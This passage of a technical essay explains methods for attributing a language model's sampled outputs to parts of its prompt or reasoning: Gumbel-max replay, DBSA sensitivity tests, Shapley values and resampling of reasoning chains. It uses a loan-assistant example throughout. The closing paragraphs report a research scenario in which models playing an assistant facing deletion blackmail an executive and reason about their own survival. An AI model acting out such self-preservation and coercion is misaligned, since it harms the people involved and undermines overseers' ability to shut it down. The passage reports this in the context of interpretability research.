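| Refused | Refused | 20 | 0 |
| Refused | Approved | 20 | 40 |
| Approved | Refused | 0 | 20 |
| Approved | Approved | 60 | 40 |

Both columns have 40 refusals with the line and 20 without it, but under the other mechanism, every applicant refused with the line would have been approved without it. The two refusal rates are consistent with any probability from 0 to 0.5 that an applicant refused with the line would still have been refused without it, and Gumbel-max gives the highest value in that range. Whatever the mechanism, the rates show that the line made the difference in at least half of the refusals, but not whether it did for a particular applicant.

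*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) gives a general version of this argument. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) describes the same problem in robotics, where two models of a robot's task can match on everything visible but attribute a given attempt to different hidden friction or contact. They can then predict different outcomes had the robot acted differently.

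Gumbel-max gets a definite answer by also assuming counterfactual stability, which means a replay can switch from the original token to another only if the change to the prompt multiplied the other token's probability by a larger factor than the original's. Removing the line halves the probability of refusal and raises that of approval, so an approval can't turn into a refusal, and the third row of the table must be zero. With only two outcomes, this is enough to determine the answer, which is 0.5.

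With three or more outcomes, stability no longer determines the answer. Beckers gives an example where three outcomes have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the second occurs. The input then changes, and the probabilities become 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Under Gumbel-max, the replay gives the first outcome with probability 0.35 and the third with 0.65. A fresh draw gives them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, which also satisfies stability.

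Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other rules are possible and defend theirs by precedent. In a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, each option has a fixed score plus independent noise, and the option with the highest total wins. With more than two options and the same noise distribution for each, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities. This is a good reason to prefer Gumbel noise in a Thurstone model, but a sampler doesn't have to follow such a model.

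The loan assistant also writes out its reasoning before it decides. Stability applies to each token given the text so far, and once one token changes, the later probabilities change too. As with Captain Maeve's ending, a replay may therefore produce a quite different response. Even under Gumbel-max, removing the line could turn an approval into a refusal, so in this case 0.5 is an upper limit.

### Does the sampler's code settle the matter?

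A deployed sampler has only one mechanism, and anyone who can read its code can tell whether it works like $Y = U$ or like $Y = U \text{ xor } X$. If the bank also has the model, the settings and the recorded draws, it can compute what its system would have done without the line. Small numerical differences between hardware runs can change the result when a decision is close.

However, the answer may depend on details unrelated to lending, such as the order of tokens in the vocabulary. A common alternative to Gumbel-max is inverse transform sampling, which lays the tokens end to end on the interval from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the token where a single random number lands. Suppose the assistant can also refer a case to a human, and removing the line changes the probabilities of refusal, referral and approval from 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.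 If refusal comes first in the order and the random number is 0.3, the assistant refuses the full application. Without the line, the same number produces a referral if the vocabulary lists referral second, and an approval if it lists approval second.

Chatzi and colleagues tried this sampler with Llama 3. The replayed text was still closer to the original than text generated with fresh draws, but not as close as with Gumbel-max.

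A bank could install a Gumbel-max sampler and save the generator's states. This would leave its output probabilities unchanged, and the order of the vocabulary would no longer matter. Replays of later decisions would then describe the system the bank runs. For earlier decisions, replays with inferred Gumbel noise would describe a sampler the bank wasn't using.

Beckers objects more fundamentally that such details shouldn't count at all. If a sampler takes its seed from the time of day, what the model would have answered to another prompt could depend on when the prompt was sent, which doesn't matter to anyone asking about the model. Beckers proposes treating each token as a true chance event with the probability the model gives it. A change to the prompt then changes the conditions for every later token, so the original run provides no information about what would have happened. The refused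 applicant would therefore have had a 20% chance of refusal without the line, the same answer as with fresh noise. Anyone who can send prompts to the model can estimate this figure, even without access to the sampler.

Beckers also argues that stability is the wrong bias for explanations, because people who want to know what made a difference look for small input changes that would have clearly changed the output, whereas stability favours outputs that stay the same.

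This is persuasive for the developer, who wants to know about the model and not about one seed, but less so for the applicant, because the random draws were part of what happened to them. If the bank's records show that the same draws would have led to approval without the line, that is a fact about the bank's system that a rate computed from fresh draws can't replace. It is still a weak reason to give someone for a refusal, since another applicant with the same file might get the opposite answer only because the sampler drew a different number.

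### Keeping the words or keeping the meaning

Gumbel-max attaches noise to tokens, so a replay favours the original token even if its meaning has changed. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, illustrate this with a text adventure. An agent meets a bear in the woods and chooses option 2, which is to hide. The researchers then ask what it would have done if a lion had approached it in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Reusing the token noise favours option 2 again, so the agent's cautious choice with the bear makes a reckless choice with the lion more likely.

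Their method adds a variable $Y$ for the meaning of an action, such as "cautious" or "courageous". It infers the noise behind the observed meaning, not the observed token, and uses that noise to get a probability for each meaning in the new situation. It then returns to actions with Bayes' rule. If the new meaning is $y'$ and the new situation is $s'$, the probability of action $a'$ is

$$P(a' \mid y', s') = \frac{P(y' \mid s', a')\,P(a' \mid s')}{P(y' \mid s')}.$$

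Suppose that in the jungle the model chooses options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and only option 2 is courageous. If the inferred meaning is "cautious", option 2 is ruled out and the probabilities of options 1 and 3 rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The calculation needs only samples from the model, so it also works without access to its internals.

Pona and colleagues compared this with token-level replay in two writing tasks. In one, they steered GPT2-XL from male towards female biographies and checked whether the person's profession stayed the same. In the other, they changed the last token of a Reddit comment and checked whether the model's continuation expressed the same emotion. The table shows how often the most probable category changed:

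| Category | Model | Abstract method | Token-level replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | GPT2-XL | 4% | 40% |
| Emotion | GPT2-XL | 2% | 32% |
| Emotion | Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 37% |

In one biography, token-level replay changed the subject from a journalist to an attorney, while the abstract method produced a different journalist. The steering still worked, since both methods gave similar proportions of male and female pronouns.

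The method partly guarantees these results, because it selects text that preserves a category and the test then measures whether that category was preserved. The classifiers were also imperfect, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of only 0.63 for emotions. The abstract method's advantage was smaller when another language model invented the categories. For emotions with Llama, the category changed in 41% of cases under the abstract method and 67% under token-level replay. For the text-adventure benchmark, the paper reports individual scenes but no overall score.

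Pona and colleagues list two limitations of the method. It needs many samples, and someone has to choose the categories. Categories that are too broad hide differences that matter, while overly narrow ones make the results sensitive to wording again. For the loan assistant, the natural categories are refusal and approval, so the letter's wording could vary without changing its category. The method would still need a rule for how the noise behind a refusal carries over to the altered application, and more than one such rule fits the two refusal rates.

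## Explaining how the prompt shapes the output distribution

The two refusal rates are consistent with more than one explanation of a single refusal, but the rates themselves are hard to dispute. Anyone who runs the loan assistant enough times will find that it refuses this application 40% of the time with the line in the prompt and 20% of the time without it. The rates may be enough for a developer who wants to explain the assistant's overall behaviour rather than one decision.

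Explanations of the output distribution depend on the model, the prompt and the settings, so they don't change between runs. Two applicants with identical files therefore get the same explanation even if the assistant refused one and approved the other, although scores for their stored responses would differ.

The bank can also use these rates to predict refusals. If 1,000 people submit this same file, it can expect about 400 refusals, usually within 30 of that number. Without the line, it can expect about 200. An auditor can check this forecast with new runs, but can't check an explanation of a single past run that way. The forecast holds only while the model, prompt and settings stay the same, so the bank would need to measure the rates again after a model update.

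Finally, chance affects only the estimate of the difference between the two rates, not the difference itself, and the developer can make the estimate more precise with more runs.

### From one response to all of them

The score for a single response leads directly to a measure for the whole distribution. For a response $y$, the line's score is the logarithm of $P(y \mid x)/P(y \mid x')$, where $x$ is the full application and $x'$ is the application without the line. Suppose a developer samples many responses to the full application, scores each one and takes the average. As the number of responses grows, the average approaches

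$$D = \sum_y P(y \mid x) \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x')}.$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For the loan decision, where a refusal scores 0.69 and an approval −0.29, the divergence is 0.4 × 0.69 − 0.6 × 0.29, or about 0.10 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

The average score is never negative, though single scores can be, and it is zero only if removing the line leaves every probability unchanged. Averaging removes the dependence on which response was drawn, but a divergence of 0.10 doesn't show whether the line makes refusal more or less likely. A developer should therefore also report the refusal rates with and without the line.

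The number measures how easily someone who sees only the assistant's decisions could tell whether the line was in the application. If it was, each decision adds 0.10 on average to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the right answer. Starting from even odds, it takes about 29 runs to reach odds of 20 to 1.

The divergence depends on how the developer groups the responses. In the earlier example with two refusal letters, the line raised the probability of the letter about missed payments from 0.02 to 0.30 and lowered that of the letter about income from 0.18 to 0.10. If the developer treats the two letters as separate outcomes, the divergence is 0.58 nats, of which 0.10 comes from the decision and 0.48 from the line's influence on which refusal letter the assistant writes. Grouping responses can never increase the divergence, so the divergence between exact texts is an upper limit on the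 divergence between decisions. It may be much higher if the texts repeat details such as the applicant's name.

Computing the divergence from texts requires token probabilities, which many companies don't provide. The divergence can also be infinite, because the log ratio for a response has no finite value if top-p truncation gives that response zero probability without the line. Several methods avoid both problems by comparing samples of text.

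### Testing a prompt word by word

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, present a method for models that users can reach only by sending prompts. They call it Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, or DBSA. For each word in the prompt, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4 suggests a few close substitutes. For "accused", these are "alleged", "charged" and "indicted".
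2. The model responds many times to the original prompt and to each version with a substitute. The published code asks for 40 responses by default, and the experiments used a temperature of 1.
3. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
4. The program compares the distances between the two groups of responses with the distances inside each group.
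5. It then shuffles the responses between the groups 500 times and repeats the comparison. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

The comparison in step 4 uses the energy distance, $E = 2A - B - C$. $A$ is the average distance between a response to the original prompt and a response to the altered one. $B$ is the average distance between two responses to the original prompt, and $C$ is the same average for the altered prompt.

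The loan figures show why the method subtracts the last two terms. Suppose the embedding places all refusals at one point and all approvals at another, one unit away. A decision made with the line differs from one made without it 44% of the time, so $A$ is 0.44. But two decisions on the full application differ 48% of the time, so $A$ alone would suggest that the line has no effect. Two decisions made without the line differ 32% of the time. The energy distance is therefore 2(0.44) − 0.48 − 0.32 = 0.08, which is above zero because the line has an effect.

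DBSA averages the results over a word's substitutes and all its occurrences, then shades the prompt to show which words matter most. In a contract for a software project, "agreement", "California" and "AI software" had a large influence on the model's advice, while "product" and "governed" had little. In another legal example, the advice was sensitive to a person's name, which should have been irrelevant. In a medical note about a 45-year-old man with signs of heart failure, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect. Rauba and colleagues took this as confirmation that the model's recommendations were stable.

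Rauba and colleagues also tried three ways of measuring the distance between embeddings, which gave similar rankings of words. Rankings from seven different models had little in common, with rank correlations from −0.07 to 0.44 (0.14 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5). They concluded that different models are sensitive to different words. Sampling noise would also lower the correlations, and comparing two separate analyses of the same model would show by how much.

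### What the test can miss

A close substitute keeps most of a word's meaning, so changing "two missed payments" to "a couple of missed payments" may leave the assistant's response the same, even if its decision depends entirely on those payments. DBSA is therefore better at finding places where a small rewording changes the answer than at finding the facts the answer depends on. Some substitutes are also closer to the original than others. The formal definition of sensitivity accounts for this by dividing the change in the output by the size of the change in the prompt, but the algorithm leaves out this division, so a word can rank highly just because GPT-4 found no good synonym for it.

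Averaging the p-values is harder to defend. Suppose three substitutes for a word have p-values of 0.001, 0.6 and 0.7. The first is strong evidence of an effect, but the average is 0.43, so the word appears to have no effect. If a word has no influence and the three tests are independent, the average falls below 0.05 only about 0.06% of the time, compared with the 5% that users would expect. Such a strict test misses many real effects, so finding no significant words in the medical note is weak evidence of stability.

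Another difficulty is that the pairwise scores are not independent. Forty responses to each prompt give 780 pairs within each group and 1,600 between the groups, but all these pairs come from 80 responses, so one unusual response affects dozens of them. The main procedure handles this correctly because it shuffles whole responses. An alternative version in the paper's appendix shuffles the pairwise scores as if they were independent, which makes its p-values unreliable.

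The same three researchers had introduced the underlying test in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) and developed it further in their 2025 paper on hypothesis testing. In the 2025 paper, Rauba and colleagues explain that only whole responses can be shuffled safely. They also recommend dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests when testing many changes at once. Testing each word of an 80-word prompt would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0006. DBSA's 500 shuffles are too few to reach that threshold, because the smallest p-value they can support is 1/501, or about 0.002.

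In the hypothesis-testing paper, Rauba and colleagues apply the test to any change in a prompt, or to a change of model. In one experiment, they put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. With GPT-4, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect. Among four unrelated roles, the comedian and the reviewer for an AI conference had a significant effect, but the child and the robot from the future did not.

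These results depended heavily on the embedding. In a follow-up test, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's Ada embeddings, but all four did with each of three other embedding models. The choice of statistic also mattered. All eight roles had a significant effect when measured by energy distance, but only two did when measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, the paper's main statistic. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of significance as fairly consistent across distance measures.

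The size of an effect is often more informative than its statistical significance, since a sensitive enough test will detect trivial changes in wording. The child and the comedian had by far the largest effects with the three alternative embeddings, as one would expect.

A result that isn't significant means only that no shift in meaning was detected with the chosen measure. Shifts were also harder to detect in long prompts. At 800 and 900 tokens, none of the eight roles had a significant effect, and many loan applications are longer than that.

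The version with the Jensen-Shannon divergence can also miss an effect, because it compares similarities among the original responses with similarities between the original and altered responses, but ignores similarities among the altered responses. Suppose the embedding captures only the decision, the assistant refuses half the time, and deleting a line stops every refusal. Two responses to the original application agree 50% of the time, and so do a response to the original and a response to the altered application, so the measured effect would be close to zero. The energy distance also includes comparisons among the altered responses, which all agree, so it would be 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

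The paper's most useful experiment for an auditor may be the one about heart-disease advice. It includes prompt changes that should affect the advice, such as a different cholesterol level, and others that should not, such as a different name. The auditor can count how often the test detects each kind. Phi-3 did best when the false-alarm limit was 1%, and Mistral-7B did best when it was 5%. A bank could do the same with changes to an applicant's debts and name.

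### Dividing an effect among several lines

Testing lines separately doesn't show how they work together. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, measures what a line adds to every possible combination of the other lines and takes a weighted average:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq X \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|X|-|S|-1)!}{|X|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

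Here $X$ is the set of lines, $S$ is a combination that leaves out line $i$, and $v$ is the payoff, which for the loan could be the probability of refusal. Suppose the bank varies the line from the earlier examples and one other line:

| Lines in the application | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.40 |
| First only | 0.35 |
| Second only | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

The first line adds 0.25 when the second is absent and 0.20 when it is present, so its share is the average, 0.225. The second adds 0.10 when the first is absent and 0.05 when it is present, so its share is 0.075. The shares sum to 0.30, the difference between having both lines and having neither. This property, called efficiency, is one of the main attractions of Shapley values, because the shares account for the whole difference without counting any of it twice.

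*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) proves that sampling can stop the lines' shares from adding up to the correct total. The calculation uses each combination of lines several times. The payoff for "first only" counts in favour of the first line and against the second, so it cancels when the shares are added. But if the program reruns the model each time it needs that payoff, it may get a refusal once and an approval the next time, and the two payoffs don't cancel.

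In the next table, 1 stands for a refusal and 0 for an approval:

| Lines in the application | Draws for the first line's share | Draws for the second line's share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The first line's share is 1 and the second's is 0.5. These add up to 1.5, but adding both lines raises the payoff by only 1. The extra 0.5 arises because "first only" gave two different results.

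Naudot and colleagues restore efficiency with a cache. Their program runs the model once for each combination and reuses the stored result wherever that combination comes up. The shares are 1 and 0 using only the left-hand column of draws, and 0.5 and 0.5 using only the right-hand column. Both pairs add up to 1, but they are quite different explanations of the same assistant, and neither is close to the 0.225 and 0.075 that the probabilities give.

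Caching therefore makes the arithmetic consistent by explaining whichever draws the program stored. Naudot and colleagues warn that this may mislead users by making the model look less random than it is. The shares also still depend partly on chance. Even a line with no influence on the decision can receive credit, because the outputs with and without it are drawn separately. The proof that an irrelevant line scores zero applies only if the stored outputs are the same with and without the line.

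A better payoff is the average over many runs of each combination. As the number of runs increases, the averages approach the probabilities in the first table, and the Shapley values then explain the output distribution. Naudot and colleagues point out that averaging alone doesn't restore efficiency if the program redraws samples each time it needs a payoff. Storing one average for each combination solves both problems.

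A program with access to the model's probabilities can avoid sampling. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses Shapley values to measure how much models that take both images and text rely on each type of input. It computes the payoff from the probabilities of the answer options, so the same input always gives the same value. For longer answers, it scores one token position at a time along the greedy-decoded response, so the result describes the next-token distributions along that one response.

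### How much the shares vary

Naudot and colleagues tested their variants on GPT-4.1 mini at a temperature of 0.2. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. The payoff for a shortened list was the similarity between its answer and a single sampled answer to the full list. They used the Shapley calculation without a cache as the reference.

The cached version agreed with the reference most consistently, whatever the number of symptoms. Removing one symptom at a time gave results that fluctuated much more. Calculating Shapley values within a moving window of three symptoms fell in between. The reference contained sampling noise too, so agreement with it is only a rough measure of accuracy.

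With ten symptoms, the cache also cuts the full calculation from about 10,000 model calls to 1,024. The moving window needs only 36 different prompts.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) measured the noise directly in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*. They want to pay writers according to what each source document adds to an AI summary. In their experiments, GPT-4o summarizes Amazon reviews in answer to a shopper's question and then rates the summary from 0 to 10. Each review's Shapley value is its share of the rating.

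Temperature affected both steps. The average similarity between repeated summaries fell as the temperature rose:

| Temperature | Similarity between repeated summaries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 |

Ye and Yoganarasimhan then kept the summaries fixed and varied only the temperature of the rating step. The Shapley values varied least at temperature 0, slightly more at 0.1, and much more at 0.5 and 1.0. Some variation remained even at 0, which they attribute to small computational differences in the hardware.

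Using a temperature of 0.1 and averaging four ratings of each summary cut the variance of the Shapley values from about 0.25 to 0.05, and the standard deviation from 0.5 to about 0.22 points. The remaining variation can still change the order of reviews with similar values. For one question about a game controller, for example, the second, third and fourth most valuable reviews were worth 1.61, 1.58 and 1.44 points.

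Repeated ratings can't remove the randomness in the summaries, which accounted for about 53% of the variance in scores. In a small test with two ratings per summary, averaging over two summaries instead of one reduced the variance of the Shapley values from 0.151 to 0.032, although each figure came from only six repetitions. An expected payoff is a good choice for paying reviewers, who would have reason to complain if their income depended on which summary the sampler produced.

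### Looking at many responses at once

A test can show that a distribution changed without showing how. Researchers usually read the outputs to find out, but several whom Reif and colleagues interviewed found long lists overwhelming. One had set the temperature to zero to avoid the problem.

To address this, Reif and colleagues built GROVE, a tool that draws many responses as a single graph. Each word is a node, and each response is a line that runs through its words from left to right. GROVE merges nodes where two responses have the same word or a similar one in a similar context. Words that appear in more responses are larger. Colours distinguish responses to different prompts, and a list beside the graph gives the full texts.

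Merging responses into one graph can suggest responses that never occurred. Suppose one letter reads "We refuse the loan because income is low" and another reads "We approve the loan because income is steady". The merged graph also contains the path "We refuse the loan because income is steady". GROVE reduces this risk by drawing each real response as one continuous line.

The graph makes repetition easy to see. When Reif and colleagues asked a model to invent a historical figure, most of the characters were called Elara. When they asked for a Greek god or goddess at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, the answer was always Zeus, and only the phrasing changed.

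Three online studies compared the graph with a plain list, using descriptions of monsters and places for a fantasy game:

| Task | Participants in the comparison | More accurate display | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets is more diverse | 36 | Graph | 12 points |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 responses | 26 | List | 6 points |
| Find specific differences between two sets of 20 | 40 | List | 10 points |

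In the first task, the correct answer was always the set with the higher temperature. Temperature is a reasonable stand-in for diversity, but the Zeus example shows that a higher temperature doesn't always produce more varied answers. The comparisons also left out people who ran out of time on one of the displays, including 18 of the 44 in the second study.

The third task is the most relevant to a developer who wants to know what a line in the prompt changes, and the list worked better on that task. About 80% of participants' comments on combining the two displays were positive, but the studies didn't measure accuracy with the combination. *LLMbench* (2026) describes a tool that runs a prompt between three and twenty times and shows each response on its own card with its own statistics.

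The graph works best for short responses with a similar structure. For stories about Seattle at a temperature of 1, it was too tangled to read, and adding more responses to such a graph only makes it denser.

### Cost, rare responses and averages

Explaining a distribution requires many more runs than explaining one response. DBSA requires at least 9,640 responses for an 80-word prompt, with three substitutes per word and 40 responses to each version. Exact Shapley values for eight reviews require 255 summaries, which cost Ye and Yoganarasimhan about $1.30 per question. They estimate that a search engine would spend over $520 million a month to do this for 400 million monthly questions.

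A developer can avoid many of these runs by testing only the lines that matter, or by scoring whole passages before single words. To measure an instruction's average effect across applications, the developer can run each of 1,000 applications once with the instruction and once without it, then compare the two refusal rates. But a bank that wants the rates for each applicant's file still has to run that file many times.

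Rare responses are a more serious problem. A response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 runs, so it will usually be missing from a test or a graph. The divergence can also make a change in a rare response look unimportant, because it weights outcomes by probability, not harm. If a line raises the probability of a dangerous response from 0.0001 to 0.01, the divergence is only about 0.04 nats, less than half the figure for the loan. The remedy is to define the dangerous outcome in advance and estimate its probability separately, which takes more runs the rarer the outcome is.

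The last objection is that an average may not describe any actual run. In the coin-toss example, the line reversed the answer for every toss but left the distribution unchanged, so the divergence would be zero. This doesn't matter to the developer, since removing the line wouldn't change how often each answer appears. But a person who received one of those answers could fairly say that the line determined which answer they got.

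An average can also combine different kinds of run. Suppose that in 40 of 100 runs, the loan assistant concludes in its reasoning that the applicant can't afford the loan, and 38 of those runs end in refusal, compared with only 2 of the other 60. The refusal rate is 0.4, but hardly any run has a 40% chance of refusal once the reasoning is under way. To find where the runs diverge, a researcher has to generate new continuations from points within the reasoning.

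## Resampling from the middle of a chain of reasoning

All the runs start from the same application, but the assistant concludes that the applicant can't afford the loan in only some of them. The runs differ because the sampler picks different words, which then become part of the model's input and affect what it generates next.

Developers train reasoning models to reason at length before answering. A long calculation doesn't fit into the prediction of a single token, so the model writes intermediate results as text and reads them back, and the sampler chooses that text partly at random. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single trajectory is therefore not enough to explain a reasoning model, since it shows only one of the ways the computation could have gone. In conference slides from 2026, Macar and colleagues compare the written reasoning to a network's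 activations, because both carry the intermediate state. However, the input determines the activations, while another run on the same prompt may produce quite different reasoning.

### Cutting a trajectory and continuing it

To find out how one sentence in a stored chain of reasoning affected the answer, a researcher keeps the text before that sentence and samples many new continuations from the model, each running to a final answer. The researcher then does the same with the sentence included and compares the two distributions of answers.

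Suppose the sentence is "The applicant can't afford this loan", and nothing earlier in the reasoning has changed the odds of refusal. Continuations sampled from just before the sentence end in refusal 40% of the time, and those sampled from just after it do so 95% of the time. The sentence therefore raises the refusal rate by 55 points. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) calls this difference a step's "advantage".

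But 40 of every 100 continuations from just before the sentence reach the same conclusion anyway, so this comparison is partly between continuations that share that conclusion. Excluding those 40 lowers the baseline refusal rate to 2 in 60, or about 3%, and raises the difference to 92 points. The 55-point difference measures how much sampling this sentence changed the probability of refusal, and the 92-point difference measures how much that probability depends on the conclusion.

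Both effects are measured with new random draws after the cut, so they describe what usually follows from this point. Replaying the recorded draws instead would show what would have happened in this run.

### Single tokens that change the answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied the procedure to every token of a response. They were looking for "forking tokens", where one likely choice in place of another leads to a very different outcome. Their method has three steps:

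1. GPT-3.5 answers a question, which gives a base path.
2. At each position, the program lists up to ten tokens that have a probability of at least 5%. It puts each one in place and samples 30 continuations.
3. A second model, Gemini Flash, extracts the final answer from each continuation.

If $o_{t,w}$ is the answer distribution after token $w$ at position $t$, the distribution at that position is the average over the possible tokens:

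$$o_t = \sum_w P(w \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\, o_{t,w}.$$

In the loan example, suppose the next word is "can't" with probability 0.4, which leads to refusal 95% of the time, or "can" with probability 0.6, which leads to refusal 3.3% of the time. The refusal rate at that position is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.033 ≈ 0.4. Once the sampler has drawn "can't", the rate at the next position is 0.95.

Bigelow and colleagues then use a statistical model to detect such sudden changes. They measure how far each $o_t$ is from the distribution at the start and fit the distances with straight lines that may break at certain tokens. They count a path as containing a break if, under the model, at least one break is more than nine times as probable as none.

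One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the model wrote "Mia" as the 34th token. After that, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the model's confidence at about 40% at the first token and close to 100% at the last, so someone who checked only the final tokens would have seen no sign of doubt. Other forks were harder to anticipate, such as one in a maths problem about electricity use, where the leading answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by" after "weekly consumption".

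The tests covered about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The model detected at least one break in 27% to 43% of the paths for maths word problems and factual questions, and in 63% of the paths for a puzzle about the last letters of names. It detected none in a simple coin-flip task and few in short stories, where the prompt allowed only two endings.

They also estimated how likely a response was to reach its end without the sampler drawing a token that would have greatly changed the outcome. Small risks add up, so if each of 100 tokens carries a 1% risk, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%. The average estimates for the seven tasks ranged from 13% to 33%.

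These survival figures may be too low. The calculation weights each continuation by its probability, even though sampling already produces likely continuations more often. A 100-token continuation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 counts about 130,000 times as much as one whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8. One continuation out of 30 can therefore determine the estimate, and two estimates can differ widely by chance. The coin-flip task gives some reason to suspect that the figures are too low, because its average survival estimate was only 20% even though no path contained a break.

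### From tokens to sentences

Reasoning models write far more text than GPT-3.5 did, and a single token rarely expresses a complete step. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 100 continuations from the start of each sentence. Their reasoning model was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model. From 1,000 maths problems, they chose ten that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trajectory, which averaged 144 sentences.

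Earlier researchers often interrupted a model and made it answer at once. This can miss the importance of a sentence that starts a useful calculation, because the model must answer before doing the calculation. One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five base-16 digits of four bits each make 20 bits, which wrongly counts a leading zero. In sentence 13, it proposes converting the number to decimal instead, which eventually leads to the right answer, 19. Resampling shows a sharp rise in accuracy at sentence 13, but forcing an immediate answer there does not.

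To measure a sentence's importance, Bogdan and colleagues compare answers after the original sentence $S_i$ with answers after a replacement $T_i$ that has a different meaning:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A \mid S_i)\,\bigr].$$

$A$ stands for the answers with the sentence kept, and $A'$ for those with it replaced. $\not\approx$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning, according to an embedding model. For the loan sentence, the importance is 2.75 nats. If the researcher kept replacements that repeat the original conclusion, it would be 1.14 nats.

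Sentences that made plans or expressed doubt, including those that reversed an earlier step, influenced the answer most. Sentences that did calculations were the most common kind but had less influence. This fits the base-16 example, where the later arithmetic mostly followed from the decision to convert.

Bogdan and colleagues looked for the same pattern inside the network. Some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between positions, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Those sentences tended to have more effect on later text, but the correlation was only 0.22. The researchers also blocked all attention to a sentence and measured the effect on later sentences, which correlated with the resampling results at 0.20. These correlations are positive but too weak for one method to replace another.

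### How much of the movement is noise

With 30 continuations per position, a refusal rate of 0.4 has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so estimates at neighbouring tokens will often differ by ten points or more even when the underlying rate is the same. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the apparent change between positions comes from this sampling noise. They generated 1.77 billion tokens with two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions, using 200 continuations at every token or sentence, and 1,000 for two questions.

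With more continuations, the curves became smooth almost everywhere. Quadrupling the number of continuations roughly halved the disagreement between independent estimates, as expected if the disagreement is due to chance. Most tokens made little difference to the answer, and the small ups and downs in earlier plots were largely sampling noise. A few sharp breaks remained, so the 2024 paper's central claim holds up better than its suggestion that a response could change course at almost any point.

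The smoothness also reduces the number of continuations needed for resampling. Bigelow and colleagues first divide the path at its breaks, then combine the counts from neighbouring positions within each segment, giving nearer positions more weight. With cuts at every fourth token, 5 continuations give estimates about as accurate as 25 without smoothing, and 30 give estimates about as accurate as 100. At the largest breaks, where accuracy matters most, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. Cutting only every 32 tokens missed breaks altogether. The method's 90% intervals contained the observed value only 48% to 64% of the time on the two development questions, and Bigelow and colleagues recommend against using them.

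Only sampling continuations shows whether the choice of token at a position affects the answer. Looking for positions where the next-token distribution is spread over several tokens requires no continuations, but *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) shows that this method flags choices such as "company" or "company's", which have no effect on the answer.

### Ideas that come back

A sentence can look unimportant because the model soon restates its idea after the sentence is removed. If a researcher removes "The applicant can't afford this loan" and the model writes much the same thing three sentences later, the refusal rate may hardly change.

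Macar and colleagues measure this persistence, which they call resilience. Their program resamples from the sentence's position and finds the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original. If the match is close enough, the program resamples again from the matching sentence's position. It repeats this until it finds no close match, and the resilience score is the number of close matches it found.

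They then define a stricter importance, "counterfactual++", which uses only continuations where the idea never returns:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\,\|\,p(A \mid S_i)\,\bigr].$$

Suppose that, for another application, 30 of 100 continuations return to the idea later. Of those 30, 27 end in refusal, compared with 7 of the other 70. Replacing the sentence once lowers the refusal rate from 95% to 34%. Among the continuations that never return to the idea, the rate is 10%.

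The lower refusal rate may come from how the continuations were selected rather than from keeping the idea out. An assistant that misreads a debt as larger than it is may be more likely both to return to the idea and to refuse. Selecting continuations without the idea would then exclude many of these misreadings, which would lower the refusal rate even if the sentence itself had no effect.

Macar and colleagues used the measure on a scenario that Lynch and colleagues designed at Anthropic in 2025. A model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails in its inbox that Kyle, the chief technology officer, plans to wipe Alex at 5pm and is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair. Their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", so one possible explanation is that a drive for self-preservation caused the blackmail.

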